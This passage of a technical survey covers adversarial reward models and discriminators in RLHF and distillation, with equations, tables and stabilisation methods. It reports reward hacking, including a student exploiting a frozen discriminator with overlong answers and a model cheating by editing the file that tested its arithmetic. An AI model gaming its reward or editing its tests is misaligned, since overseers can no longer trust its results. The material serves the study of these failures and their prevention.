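| Task | MR, 500 labels | APPO, 500 | MR, 1,000 labels | APPO, 1,000 | IQL, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button press | 10.1 | 53.5 | 8.5 | 59.0 | 88.3 |
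| Button press, wall | 0.3 | 64.3 | 0.5 | 63.0 | 56.3 |
| Dial turn | 61.4 | 81.0 | 69.4 | 81.4 | 75.4 |
| Box close | 29.1 | 18.2 | 27.0 | 34.2 | 93.4 |
| Sweep | 87.0 | 26.8 | 87.5 | 17.4 | 98.3 |
| Sweep into | 28.4 | 24.1 | 26.0 | 18.2 | 78.8 |
| Drawer open | 98.0 | 87.7 | 98.4 | 98.6 | 100.0 |
| Lever pull | 79.3 | 75.8 | 89.0 | 77.0 | 98.5 |

APPO beat MR in 8 of the 16 comparisons. Its average rank among five methods was 2.125, against 2.316 for MR and 3.06 or worse for the other three. APPO's mean success rate was 55%, compared with 50% for MR, but its lead came entirely from the two button tasks. On the other six tasks, MR averaged 65% and APPO 53%. Kang and Oh describe APPO as better than or comparable to the baselines on almost every dataset, but on the sweeping task it was 60 points behind with 500 labels and 70 points behind with 1,000.

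On the dial and walled button tasks, APPO did better than IQL trained on the true reward. Better use of the labels cannot explain this, because no learned reward contains more information than the true one. The two methods must differ in how well they learn from recorded data on those tasks, regardless of the reward. This probably also explains some of the differences between APPO and MR, both where APPO did better and where MR did.

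APPO has only one algorithm-specific setting, the weight on the adversarial part, while the competing methods have at least two. APPO tolerates a wide range of values for this weight. Kang and Oh also varied the number of labels between 100 and 2,000 and found APPO about as robust to this as MR.

### Other pessimistic methods

Like SPAC and APPO, *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* (Gupta, Fisch and colleagues, 2025) starts from the problem that reward and preference models are unreliable outside the data that people compared. It proposes pessimistic training objectives that provably resist overoptimisation, and two practical algorithms for optimising them, P3O and PRPO. An earlier version of the paper, *P3O*, applies pessimism to both reward models and pairwise preference functions. A pairwise function gives the probability that one response beats another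 without scoring either, so it can also represent circular preferences. The uncertainty is then in the predicted win rates, so a pessimistic method has to underestimate how often the policy's responses would win.

More recent work has kept the worst-case reward but dropped the alternating training. Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026) optimise DPO against the worst reward in an uncertainty set that depends on the data. They show that fine-tuning an ordinary DPO model directly gives the robust optimal policy. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies pessimism to best-of-N sampling, where a model writes several responses and a reward model picks one, so there is no policy to train. It builds on random network distillation, in which one network learns to copy a fixed random network on familiar inputs, so a large copying error marks an unfamiliar input. The paper proves that its method beats ordinary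 best-of-N in a simplified setting with linear and two-layer networks, which is meant to aid intuition and not to model language realistically.

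## Instability when both players are neural networks

The two-answer game cycles because of the update rules themselves, even with exact probabilities and rewards, and its path keeps returning to where it has been. When both players are neural networks, training can also break down in ways that do not repeat, together called *instability*. Scores, weights or response lengths may grow without limit (*divergence*). The policy may end up giving almost the same response to every prompt, or the reward model may stop distinguishing between the policy's responses (*collapse*). A run may also succeed with one step size or starting model and fail with a slightly different one. Averaging the policies does not fix instability, because the averaging argument needs both players to have low regret, which nobody can guarantee for neural networks.

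### Where the pattern comes from

Generative adversarial networks (GANs), introduced in 2014, set up the same kind of contest. A generator $G$ turns random noise $z$ into samples, and a discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that a sample is real:

$$\min_G \max_D\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{data}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_z[\log(1 - D(G(z)))].$$

If the discriminator is optimal for the current generator, this objective measures the Jensen–Shannon divergence between real data and generated samples, which the generator reduces. Wasserstein GANs replace the logarithms with a difference of scores, $\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_z[f(G(z))]$, and limit how steep the score function $f$ may be. Apart from its sign, this difference is the relative value with real data in place of the reference policy.

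Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, applied this contest to policies. Their learner has recordings of an expert but no reward. Earlier methods looked for a reward that makes the expert optimal, and ran reinforcement learning to completion for every candidate reward. Ho and Ermon showed that the reward and policy found this way form a saddle point, and searched for it directly. In each round, the discriminator takes one gradient step to better separate the policy's actions from the expert's, and the policy takes one step towards actions that the discriminator attributes to the expert. Each policy step is limited in KL divergence from the old policy because the gradient estimates are noisy.

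The method was tested on nine simulated control tasks with small networks. On the harder tasks it almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, however few recordings it had. On a simulated humanoid it matched the expert, while supervised imitation never got above 60%. It needed about as much interaction with the simulator as ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward.

Theory gives little assurance that such training converges. The proof by Daskalakis and colleagues for optimistic GAN updates covers payoffs that are linear in each player's parameters, which excludes neural networks. The two-answer game does allow a local result for the usual discriminator loss. Suppose there are no human comparisons and the reward model minimises a Bradley–Terry loss that puts the reference policy's response ahead of the policy's. Near the saddle point its gradient is $x/2 + d/8$,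 and simultaneous gradient steps change the distance by a factor of

$$\sqrt{1 - \tfrac{\eta}{8} + \tfrac{\eta^2}{2}}$$

per step, so they converge for $\eta$ below 0.25. At $\eta = 0.1$, 69% of the distance remains after 100 steps. With the plain difference of scores, the distance grows to 164%. The friction again comes from the curvature of the loss, which is largest when the two responses score about equally.

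### A reward that changes with the policy

This friction disappears in several ways when both players are neural networks. Xu and colleagues attribute the instability to the policy training against a different reward model at each stage.

Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, work out how the reward moves. They study *distillation*, in which a small student model learns from the answers of a larger teacher. A discriminator learns to score the teacher's answers above the student's, and its score is the student's reward. If $\tau$ is the teacher's distribution and $q$ the distribution of the student answers in the discriminator's training data, the best possible score is

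$$r(q\text{-trained}) = \log\frac{\tau(a)}{q(a)} + \text{constant}.$$

In their example, the teacher gives A 80% of the time and the student 20%, so the best discriminator scores A 2.77 points above the alternative. If one large policy step then takes the student to 95% A, the best discriminator scores it 1.56 points below, even though the teacher has not changed.

The discriminator can also forget earlier failures. Suppose the student used to invent facts and now refuses to answer. If the discriminator trains only on the latest answers, it gets no more examples of invented facts, so it may no longer give such answers low scores when the student produces them again.

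Freezing the reward stops this movement but brings back reward hacking. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained a discriminator on a fixed student's answers, froze it and used it as the reward. After about 300 steps the student was exploiting it with answers of up to 1,300 tokens. When they kept updating the discriminator, training ran for thousands of steps without this problem. Their reported scores are weaker evidence of stability because they come only from the checkpoint in each experiment with the highest GPT-4o score among those with an acceptable response length.

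### An adversary that separates the two sources completely

The discriminator's task is often easy at first because the policy's answers differ obviously from the reference answers. Once it scores every reference answer five points above the policy's answer, each pair contributes only 0.7% of the maximum gradient, so the discriminator almost stops learning and the friction from its loss nearly disappears.

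Reinforcement learning improves the policy by comparing its responses with each other. If the discriminator relies on a feature that all of those responses share, such as being shorter than the reference answers, they all get about the same low score, and the remaining differences are mostly accidental. GRPO, the algorithm in most of these studies, samples a group of responses to each prompt and rewards each one relative to the group average. The usual version then divides by the group's standard deviation, which can make an accidental difference of 0.01 as large as a real one, but without that division the policy barely changes.

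Ye and colleagues tested how much the starting point matters. They warmed up both networks for one epoch on the teacher's answers, the student by ordinary fine-tuning and the discriminator on pairs of answers. After adversarial training, a seven-billion-parameter student scored 50.8 with GPT-4o as the judge. Skipping the student's warm-up lowered the score to 49.7, which they attribute to the discriminator telling the student's answers from the teacher's too easily. Skipping the discriminator's warm-up lowered it to 49.0, slightly below the 49.2 from fine-tuning on the teacher's answers without a discriminator.

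Stability also depends on which features the discriminator can use. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to write stories, using a reward that combined an AI judge's verdict with a discriminator's probability that a person wrote the story. When the discriminator read the full stories, it relied heavily on their length, and response lengths swung widely during training. The swings shrank when the discriminator instead read short descriptions of plot, style and tone.

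### Scores with no floor

Where the comparisons carry no information, the reward model can keep lowering a score indefinitely. In the two-answer game without comparisons, suppose the policy stays near $x = 0.1$ because it learns slowly. With a step size of 0.1, the reward model lowers $d$ by 0.01 each time, and after 1,000 steps $d$ is $-10$. A mirror-ascent step for the policy is then a thousand times larger than it was at the start, even with the same step size.

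The theoretical game avoids this by keeping $d$ between $-3$ and $3$, but an ordinary neural network's output has no such limit. The steepness limit in Wasserstein GANs and the log-sigmoid that Ji and colleagues put into SPAC's loss serve a similar purpose.

### Values estimated from a handful of responses

Both players' updates are estimated only from samples of the policy's answers. If the policy gives answer A 60% of the time and B otherwise, B will outnumber A in about 17% of batches of eight. Without comparisons to fit, a reward model trained to its best response on such a batch would lower the score of B, when it should lower the score of A. The next policy update then uses this mistaken reward, and the updated policy generates the samples for the next round.

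Sampling can miss rare responses altogether. If a policy gives a certain bad answer 1% of the time, there is a 92% chance that none of eight samples will contain it. Damani and colleagues sample eight responses per prompt for the policy step but give the discriminator only one, chosen at random, so that its batches contain equal numbers of human and model texts.

### Adversarial Preference Optimization

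*Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2023), or APO, is an early attempt to play this game with language models. Its motive is *distribution shift*, the policy's drift away from the responses that people compared. APO retrains the reward model on the policy's new responses without asking people for more comparisons. Its objective is

$$\min_r\max_\pi\; V_r(\pi) - V_r(\pi_{\text{gold}}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) < \epsilon_1, \quad \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q_r) < \epsilon_2.$$

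Here $P$ is the human preference probability for a pair of responses, and $Q_r$ is the reward model's prediction of it. The second KL divergence equals the average preference loss minus a constant, so it plays the same role as $\beta L(r)$. The term $V_r(\pi_{\text{gold}})$ is the average score of "golden" answers, which stand in for the best answers people could write.

Golden answers change the purpose of the game. Suppose nobody has compared A and B, and the golden answer is always A. The relative value becomes $(x - \tfrac12)\,d$. Against any policy that sometimes gives B, the reward model's best response is $d = 3$, and the policy's best response to that is to always give A. The players stop circling because the reward that hurts the policy most also favours the golden answer. But when evidence is missing, the policy now imitates the golden answers, whether or not people would prefer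 them, instead of staying at the reference.

APO trains one player for an epoch while the other stays fixed. In the reward step, the policy writes a response to each of a set of prompts, and the reward model learns from pairs in which the golden answer is preferred to that response. APO uses the Bradley–Terry loss on these pairs, instead of the plain difference of scores, for stability. The reward model also learns from the human comparisons, weighted by $\beta_2$. In the policy step, the policy writes four responses to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and an existing method trains the policy on the scored responses. One such method, rejection sampling, fine-tunes the policy on the highest-scoring response.

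The experiment used a public dataset of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. The reward model trained on about 20,000 of its prompts, for which GPT-4 wrote the golden answers, and the policy trained on about 66,000 others. All the networks had seven billion parameters. The table covers one epoch of policy training, starting from a fine-tuned LLaMA-2 model. The scores come from a separate reward model trained on the whole training set. It gave the starting policy 0.99. The win rates are the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the trained policy's answer to the starting policy's, and the rest were losses or ties.

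| Policy method | Score, ordinary reward | Score, APO reward | Wins, ordinary reward | Wins, APO reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling | 1.23 | 1.27 | 35.8% | 36.4% |
| RRHF (a ranking loss) | 1.75 | 1.81 | 62.8% | 69.6% |
| DPO | 1.92 | 2.09 | 68.9% | 74.2% |

APO improved every method, but the choice of method mattered far more than the choice of reward model. GPT-4 both judged the outputs and wrote the golden answers, so its judgements may favour policies that learned to resemble it. Fine-tuning the policy directly on the golden answers scored 1.70, well above rejection sampling with APO. The comparison lacks a policy trained on the golden answers and then with DPO, so it cannot show that the adversarial step is the best use of those answers.

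The tests of the reward model are more informative about stability. The table gives each version's accuracy in predicting held-out human comparisons and its calibration error (the average gap between predicted and actual preference rates).

| Reward model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, human comparisons only | 63.0% | 0.019 |
| APO, first epoch | 66.7% | 0.033 |
| APO without human comparisons | 56.6% | 0.167 |
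| APO with the plain difference of scores | 63.9% | 0.067 |
| Retrained from the base model, epochs 2 and 3 | 67.1%, 67.6% | 0.025, 0.031 |
| Continued from the previous epoch, epochs 1 to 3 | 64.2%, 63.6%, 64.2% | 0.057, 0.087, 0.093 |

Without the human comparisons, the reward model learned to recognise GPT-4's answers but learned little about what people prefer, and it was too inaccurate to train a policy. Using the plain difference of scores doubled the calibration error, which is consistent with the scores having spread too far.

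The last two rows matter most for the game. In APO's main version, the reward model restarts from the base language model every epoch, so errors in its weights cannot build up across epochs. In the continued version, it keeps its weights, as a player in an ordinary alternating game would. This version produced the best policy in the second epoch but failed to train the policy in the third. The reward model's calibration error had been rising throughout, but the policy scores did not reveal the problem before the third epoch.

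The evidence covers only three epochs, with rejection sampling as the policy method. *Adversarial Preference Optimization* lists the absence of both PPO and human-written golden answers among its limitations.

### Discriminators trained online since APO

More recent studies update the discriminator after every policy step instead of once an epoch, and most train the policy to imitate demonstrations instead of fitting a reward model to human comparisons. None of those discussed here repeats APO's experiment, but they show that frequent updates can work with language models of several billion parameters.

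Ye and colleagues trained students of 3 to 14 billion parameters on about 200,000 prompts, with GPT-5-Chat as the teacher. Their method uses APO's Bradley–Terry loss without human comparisons. That combination failed as a model of human preference in APO, but recognising the teacher's answers is enough to match the teacher, which is the aim here. A 3-billion-parameter student scored 48.9 with the Bradley–Terry loss and 47.9 with a cross-entropy loss, which classifies each answer separately.

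Damani and colleagues combined a discriminator with a program that checks correctness. If a response passes the check, its reward is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a human wrote it. Otherwise, the reward is zero. In one task the model could cheat by editing the file that tested its arithmetic. Cheating spread around step 30 and then fell to almost zero, probably because the discriminator learned to recognise it. With a correctness reward alone, the cheating rate stayed above 96% at all three KL penalty weights they tried, including zero, compared with 1% with the discriminator.

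*Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (2025) trains a discriminator to judge each step of a model's reasoning. An extra reward for agreeing with reference judgements stabilized the discriminator, much as human comparisons stabilize an adversarial reward model. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) reports stable training of a reasoning model against a critic that compares its answers with an expert's, but leaves stability across a wider range of tasks for future work.

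### Which stabiliser addresses which cause

A **fitted starting point** makes separation harder at the beginning. Damani and colleagues train the discriminator alone for the first 20 steps, and *FAIL* (2026), a study of image generation, also holds the policy fixed at first. Xu and colleagues start from a reward model that already fits the human comparisons. These measures don't help if the two networks drift apart later, so Damani and colleagues also skip the discriminator's update whenever its accuracy on the newest responses reaches 80%.

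**Bounded rewards** stop the scale from growing. Damani and colleagues compared four ways to turn the discriminator's probability $D$ into a reward. If a response is 1,000 times more likely from a person than from the model, the log-odds give it 6.9, the square root of the odds gives 31.6 and $D$ itself gives 0.999. They chose $D$ because it is always positive and cannot exceed 1, which also limits noise in the policy's gradient. But $D$ barely distinguishes between poor responses. Those at odds of 1 to 1,000 and 1 to 100 get rewards of 0.001 and 0.01, while their log-odds differ by 2.3. A bounded reward therefore makes complete separation more harmful. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and Paruchuri, 2025) used a language model to search for a conversion, and the one it found made training more stable.

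**Smaller policy steps** limit the damage from a noisy batch and give the reward model time to adjust. Ho and Ermon's KL limit keeps steps small, as does a penalty on the distance from the previous policy. In *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games*, Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2024) applied such a penalty to both players in a game where an adversary writes difficult prompts and the reward model stays fixed. They proved that the duality gap of the average policies shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$ over $T$ rounds if each player finds its exact penalised optimum in every round. Their practical algorithm returns the final policies, which the theorem does not cover. They also found that, in theory, the adversary converges to a single prompt without a bonus for variety. Small steps do not prevent this form of collapse.

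A KL penalty towards the fixed reference keeps the policy from producing kinds of text the reward model was not trained on. Damani and colleagues needed one, with a weight of 0.001, to train Llama models stably, but used none in their two tasks with Qwen models. Such dependence on settings makes these methods hard to transfer from one model to another.

**Mixing in older samples** addresses both the moving reward and the forgetting. Ma and colleagues filled half of each discriminator batch with earlier teacher–student pairs, while the policy still trained only on its new responses. In their example, where the earlier students gave A half the time, mixing reduces A's initial lead from 2.77 to 2.01 points. If the student overshoots to 95% A before the stored samples change, A still leads by 0.42, so the reward, though steadier, pushes the student further past the teacher's 80%.

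In their experiments with students of seven and eight billion parameters, the older samples raised average scores by 1 to 2 percentage points with the same amount of discriminator computation. The discriminator's accuracy on new responses fell below chance once during training instead of six times. Their proof that older samples reduce reward error assumes that the reduction in noise outweighs the added bias. Whether this holds depends on how quickly the policy changes. Damani and colleagues keep two stores, one of recent responses and one sampled evenly from the whole run, and draw half of the model-written responses from each.

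| Stabiliser | Cause it addresses | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted starting point | Easy separation at the start | No effect on later drift |
| Pausing a discriminator that is too accurate | Complete separation | Adds a threshold to tune |
| Bounded rewards | Growing scores | Poor responses get nearly equal rewards |
| Smaller policy steps | Sampling noise, moving reward | Slower training |
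| KL penalty towards the reference | Drift into unfamiliar responses | Moves the saddle point |
| Older samples | Moving reward, forgetting | The reward lags behind the policy |
| Human comparisons in the reward loss | Separation on irrelevant features | Works only where people compared |

Damani and colleagues used most of these at once and concluded that they had reduced the instability without eliminating it.

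The lag from older samples causes another problem in a game built on human comparisons. In the two-answer game with an 80% preference for A and $\beta = 1$, the reward model's best response to a policy that gives A 80% of the time is $d = 0$. If half of its samples come from earlier policies that gave A 50% of the time, A's average share is 65% and the reward model settles at $d = 0.62$. That reward is pessimistic about the mixture of old and new policies, but the guarantee that it does not overvalue the current policy does not hold until the stored samples catch up.

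## Who moves first, and the gradient term that is left out

SPAC and APPO retrain the reward model after every policy update, so the reward model is always trained against the latest policy. This is the order of play in a *Stackelberg game*. One player, the *leader* (here the policy), commits to a move. The other, the *follower* (here the reward model), sees that move and plays its best response, and the leader chooses its move knowing this. A change in the leader's move therefore affects its payoff both directly and through the follower's response. The policy updates in SPAC and APPO account for only the direct effect. Whether omitting the indirect effect matters depends on what the follower minimises.

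### The leader's full gradient

Suppose the policy, with weights $\phi$, leads and maximises $J(\phi,\theta)$. The reward model, with weights $\theta$, follows and minimises $G(\phi,\theta)$. Let $\theta^*(\phi)$ be its best response. The leader's payoff is $F(\phi) = J(\phi,\theta^*(\phi))$, and by the chain rule

$$\nabla F = \nabla_\phi J + \Big(\frac{d\theta^*}{d\phi}\Big)^{\!\top} \nabla_\theta J .$$

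The first term is the ordinary policy gradient, which treats the reward model as fixed. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, call the second the *parameter-steering* term. To compute it, one needs to know how fast the best response moves. At the best response the follower's own gradient is zero, $\nabla_\theta G(\phi,\theta^*(\phi)) = 0$, and this holds for every $\phi$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $\phi$ gives

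$$\frac{d\theta^*}{d\phi} = -\big[\nabla^2_{\theta\theta} G\big]^{-1}\,\nabla^2_{\theta\phi} G .$$

If both players share one objective, $J = G = f$, then $\nabla_\theta J$ is the follower's own gradient, which is zero at its best response. The steering term therefore vanishes however fast the best response moves, a result known as the *envelope theorem*.

In the two-answer example with an 80% preference for A and $\beta = 1$, a policy that gives A 70% of the time has $x = 0.2$. The reward model's best response is $\sigma(d) = 0.6$, or $d = 0.405$. If the policy raises $x$ by 0.01, the reward model lowers $d$ by about 0.042. That shift has no first-order effect on $f$, because $\partial f/\partial d = x + \sigma(d) - 0.8 = 0$ here, so the full gradient is just $d = 0.405$.

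The theorem applies only if the follower has a single best response and has reached it. Without comparisons, the reward model's best response jumps from 3 to −3 at the reference policy, so the worst case has a kink and no gradient there. If reward training stops early, the steering term is small but not zero.

### SPAC and APPO write down a different game

Ji and colleagues and Kang and Oh both present their problem as a Stackelberg game, but the two players in it do not share an objective. With $W_r(\pi)$ again for the relative value, SPAC's version is

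$$\max_\pi\; W_{r_\pi}(\pi) \quad\text{where}\quad r_\pi = \arg\min_r\,\big[W_r(\pi) + \beta L(r)\big].$$

APPO uses its own consistency loss in place of $L$. Because the consistency term appears only in the reward model's objective, the envelope theorem does not apply, and the leader's full gradient includes a steering term.

At $x = 0.2$ in the example, that term is $0.2 \times (-4.17) = -0.83$, and the full gradient is $0.405 - 0.83 = -0.43$. The shared game tells the policy to give A more often, and the problem as written tells it to give A less often. The written problem has its optimum where

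$$\log\frac{0.8-x}{0.2+x} = \frac{x}{(0.8-x)(0.2+x)},$$

which gives $x \approx 0.145$, so the policy gives A about 64.5% of the time.

| Share of A | Reward model's answer $d$ | Payoff in the shared game | Payoff as written | True relative value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.386 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| 64.5% | 0.641 | 0.644 | 0.093 | 0.20 |
| 70% | 0.405 | 0.673 | 0.081 | 0.28 |
| 80% | 0 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.42 |
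| 100% | −0.847 | 0.611 | −0.424 | 0.69 |

The policy's payoff in the shared game equals its payoff in the written problem plus $\beta L(r_\pi)$, the adversary's penalty for contradicting the comparisons to lower the policy's reward. The written problem omits this term, so the policy has less to gain there by moving away from the reference. The reward model therefore always fits the comparisons at least as well at the solution of the written problem as at the solution of the shared game.

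In the example, the iterative algorithm of Ji and colleagues solves the shared game, although they say it solves the written problem. Its policy step treats the latest reward as fixed, which amounts to following $d$ alone, and the algorithm settles at 80%. To reach 64.5%, an algorithm would also have to estimate how the next reward model will differ from the current one.

The gap closes as β grows. In the example, A's share in the written problem's solution is $\tfrac12 + 0.145\beta$ until it reaches 1 at $\beta \approx 3.45$ instead of $5/3$. With $\beta = \sqrt N/2$, the two agree after about 50 comparisons. With APPO's absolute-difference loss, they agree at every β, because the reward model keeps the fitted $d$ and the steering term is zero until the policy passes a threshold.

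### Why the theorems survive

Both theorems bound how far the average of the policies falls short of the true optimum $\pi^\star$, and neither refers to the solution of the Stackelberg problem. SPAC's proof splits the shortfall much as APPO's does. Given coverage, the reward $r_t$ undervalues the optimum by at most $\beta\,[L(r_t) - L(r^\star)]$, plus errors that shrink with more data, and it overvalues the current policy by at most $\beta\,[L(r^\star) - L(r_t)]$. The two consistency terms cancel, which leaves the policy's regret, and mirror ascent keeps that small without a prediction of the next reward.

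An exact solution to the written problem would have a guarantee of the same order, although the consistency terms would then cancel only approximately. SPAC's theorem does not cover a fixed $\beta = 1$. At that value, if the 80% is accurate, the written problem's solution falls 0.49 short of always giving A, and the shared game's solution falls 0.28 short.

### When people label the policy's own answers

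The steering term matters more in iterated RLHF, where developers retrain the reward model on human judgements of the policy's latest answers. The policy still leads, but the reward model, as follower, now minimises its prediction error on those answers. That objective is neither the policy's objective nor its negative, so the envelope theorem does not imply that the steering term vanishes.

Gauthier and colleagues rewrite the term in a form that is easier to interpret. Let $\ell(q,a;\theta)$ be the reward model's loss on one answer, and let $H$ be the matrix of second derivatives of its total loss. The *influence* of an answer is how far the trained weights would move if that answer counted slightly more in the training data:

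$$\mathcal I(q,a) = -H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(q,a;\theta^*).$$

The policy determines how often each answer appears in the data, so the best response moves by the average influence of the answers that become more frequent. The full gradient then turns out to be an ordinary policy gradient with a different reward,

$$\tilde r(q,a) = r_{\theta^*}(q,a) + \big\langle \bar g,\, \mathcal I(q,a)\big\rangle, \qquad \bar g = \mathbb E_\pi[\nabla_\theta r_{\theta^*}].$$

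The usual KL penalty does not depend on $\theta$, so it carries over unchanged. The extra term is positive for an answer if training on that answer would raise the scores of the policy's answers on average.

For example, suppose people rate answer A at 0, B at 1 and C at −1, but the reward model cannot distinguish B from C. It has one score for A and a single score $s$ for both B and C. It is trained by squared error on the policy's answers, so $s$ is the average rating of the B and C answers that the policy gave. If the policy gives each answer a third of the time, $s = 0$. All three answers then have the same score, so the ordinary policy gradient is zero and the policy does not change, although always giving B would get a rating of 1.

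The steering term breaks the tie between B and C. If the policy gives B more often, $s$ rises. The term is $1 - s$ for B and $-1 - s$ for C, so their effective rewards are $s + (1-s) = 1$ and $s + (-1-s) = -1$. These are the true ratings, so a policy that follows the full gradient ends up always giving B.

The match is exact whenever the reward model is linear in its features, can add a constant to all its scores, and is trained by squared error without regularisation. At its best response, its errors average to zero over the policy's own answers, so the policy's payoff as leader equals the true average rating of those answers. With pairwise comparisons, a constant added to all scores cancels, so this argument fails. The true rating here is only what people report, so if an answer misleads them into rating it highly, the full gradient still pushes the policy towards it.

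If the reward model could score B and C separately, it would fit every rating exactly and all the influences would be zero, so the policy could not steer it. The term matters when the reward model cannot represent what people think of the policy's answers.

### Alignment collapse and the proposed correction

Gauthier and colleagues call standard iterated RLHF *myopic* because it drops the steering term. The result, which they call *alignment collapse*, is that the policy moves to answers that the reward model overrates, and retraining on those answers fails to bring it back. They explain this informally by splitting the learned reward into true quality and an error, both of which the policy gradient follows. By the time retraining corrects the error in one place, the policy has moved on to answers where the reward model is still wrong.

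Their remedy, *foresighted policy optimization* (FPO), adds the steering term to the policy's reward with a weight $\gamma$. The exact term needs the inverse of $H$, which is impractical for a large reward model. They therefore replace $H$ with the identity matrix, replace the average gradient $\bar g$ with the gradient for the answer in question, and use the reward model's current weights instead of its best response. The result is the same quantity that TracIn, an existing method for tracing predictions back to training examples, would compute. With squared error it is

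$$-\big(r_\theta(q,a) - r^\star(q,a)\big)\,\big\|\nabla_\theta r_\theta(q,a)\big\|^2 ,$$

which lowers the reward of overrated answers and raises that of underrated ones. They call this version *relaxed* FPO. In the example with A, B and C it equals the exact term.

The formula contains the true reward $r^\star$, which developers don't have. The *lookahead* version replaces the expression with the change in the answer's score at the last reward update, on the reasoning that a score that has just fallen was probably too high. For pairwise comparisons, both versions use the gap between the predicted and actual probability that the answer beats a reference answer. Relaxed FPO takes the actual probability as given, while lookahead FPO estimates the gap from the last change in the margin between the two scores.

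### Controlled experiments

In the first experiment, the policy outputs a vector of 50 numbers. True quality is bell-shaped, with a peak of 10 when the first three numbers are 2 and the rest are 0. The reward model is linear, so it cannot represent a peak. Over 300 rounds, the myopic policy put more and more weight on the 47 irrelevant numbers, and true quality dropped. Relaxed FPO ended close to the target. Gauthier and colleagues also prove that a simplified myopic process, in which the policy reaches its optimum in every round, can only move along the line set by the reward model's initial weights. It overshoots the best point on that line.

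This is a weak test of foresight, because relaxed FPO puts the true quality in the policy's objective. At the target, the squared gradient norm is 12, so with $\gamma = 0.1$ the objective weights true quality by 1.2 and the learned reward by −0.2. A policy trained directly on true quality would presumably find the target too.

The second experiment used ten numbers, and its reward model was a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units. It ran for 4,000 rounds with five random seeds, and the reward model trained on the 50 most recent answers. The myopic policy approached the optimum and then drifted away, while relaxed FPO, again with access to true quality, converged near the optimum.

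Two changes to the myopic setup also helped and are more practical. Using layers of 256 units largely removed the collapse, which fits the example where separate scores left nothing to steer. Keeping every answer since the start of training let the myopic policy approach the optimum, but enlarging the store from 1 to 500 answers did not help consistently.

The derivation assumes that the reward model's loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction. In this experiment, the loss curved downwards in at least one direction at each of 81 checkpoints. The simplified correction still pointed almost the same way as the one with the inverse of $H$, with an average cosine similarity of 0.956. But the inverse of $H$ does not describe how a best response moves where the loss curves downwards, so this similarity does not show that either formula gives the true steering term.

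### Llama-3.2-1B

The language-model experiment started from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and ran for 500 rounds with one prompt each. In every round the policy wrote eight short answers, and training made the one with the highest reward more likely. The FPO variants added their correction to the reward before choosing the answer. Training then updated only the final layer of the reward model, using a comparison between the chosen answer and a reference answer.

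Gauthier and colleagues compared the three resulting models on the 817 questions of TruthfulQA. Another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, judged the answers in pairs, with the source of each answer hidden.

| Comparison | Wins for the first | Wins for the second | Ties | Win rate of the first, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed FPO against standard | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO against standard | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
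| Relaxed against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

Lookahead FPO is the fair test, because relaxed FPO used the preference labels for all eight answers, while the standard method used a label only for the answer it had already chosen. The lookahead result is weak. It comes from one training run, and its one-sided p-value of 0.029 would roughly double in a two-sided test. On the 59 adversarial questions, lookahead FPO won 21 and lost 17, a difference well within chance.

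The lookahead correction was a fairly good estimate, though. It had the same sign as the reward model's actual error for 93% of the training answers. It also changed which answer the method chose in 224 of the 500 rounds, so the correction was active despite the small gain on TruthfulQA.

The source of the preferences is a more serious limitation. They came from a frozen copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which scored each answer by the probability it assigned to the answer's words. "True quality" in this experiment therefore means similarity to what the starting model would write. Relaxed FPO may have won partly because it kept the policy closer to the starting model, as a KL penalty would. The comparison leaves out the starting model, so it cannot show whether any of the three methods made the model more truthful.

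The judge's instructions to penalise confident false statements may also have favoured relaxed FPO, which tended to decline questions. In the published examples, relaxed FPO declined to say whether common vaccines permanently modify DNA, while the standard model correctly said that none do. General ability did not change noticeably, with all three models scoring about 49% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

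Gauthier and colleagues name the convexity assumption and the small scale as limitations. The whole language-model experiment took about ten hours, and the training ran on a laptop.

### Other ways to handle the follower's answer

*STA-RLHF* (Makar-Limanov, Prakash and colleagues, 2024) introduced the order of play that Gauthier, Bach and Jordan use, in which the policy leads and the reward model follows. According to Gauthier and colleagues, *STA-RLHF* solves the game with a heuristic algorithm of nested gradient steps and does not derive the steering term explicitly.

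A penalty can take the place of the steering term. Instead of differentiating the follower's answer, the algorithm treats both players' weights as free and charges for any distance from the follower's optimum:

$$\max_{\phi,\theta}\; J(\phi,\theta) - \rho\,\Big[G(\phi,\theta) - \min_{\theta'} G(\phi,\theta')\Big].$$

The bracket is zero only when the follower plays a best response. By the envelope theorem, computing the gradient of the inner minimum requires the best response but no second derivatives. In the written problem at $\beta = 1$, A's share is 65.3% when the weight $\rho$ is 10, and it approaches 64.5% as $\rho$ increases.

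*Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF* (Shen, Yang and Chen, 2024) applies a penalty method to a broad class of two-level reinforcement-learning problems. Gauthier and colleagues credit it with the first penalty-based algorithm for such problems that provably converges. They add that the penalty enforces the follower's optimality conditions, that the algorithm has to solve the inner problem nearly to convergence in every outer round, and that it reverses the order of play, so the reward model leads. Kang and Oh point out that the proof concerns convergence of the optimisation when the policy can collect new data. Unlike the theorems for SPAC and APPO, it does not bound the number of comparisons a policy needs to come close to the true optimum.

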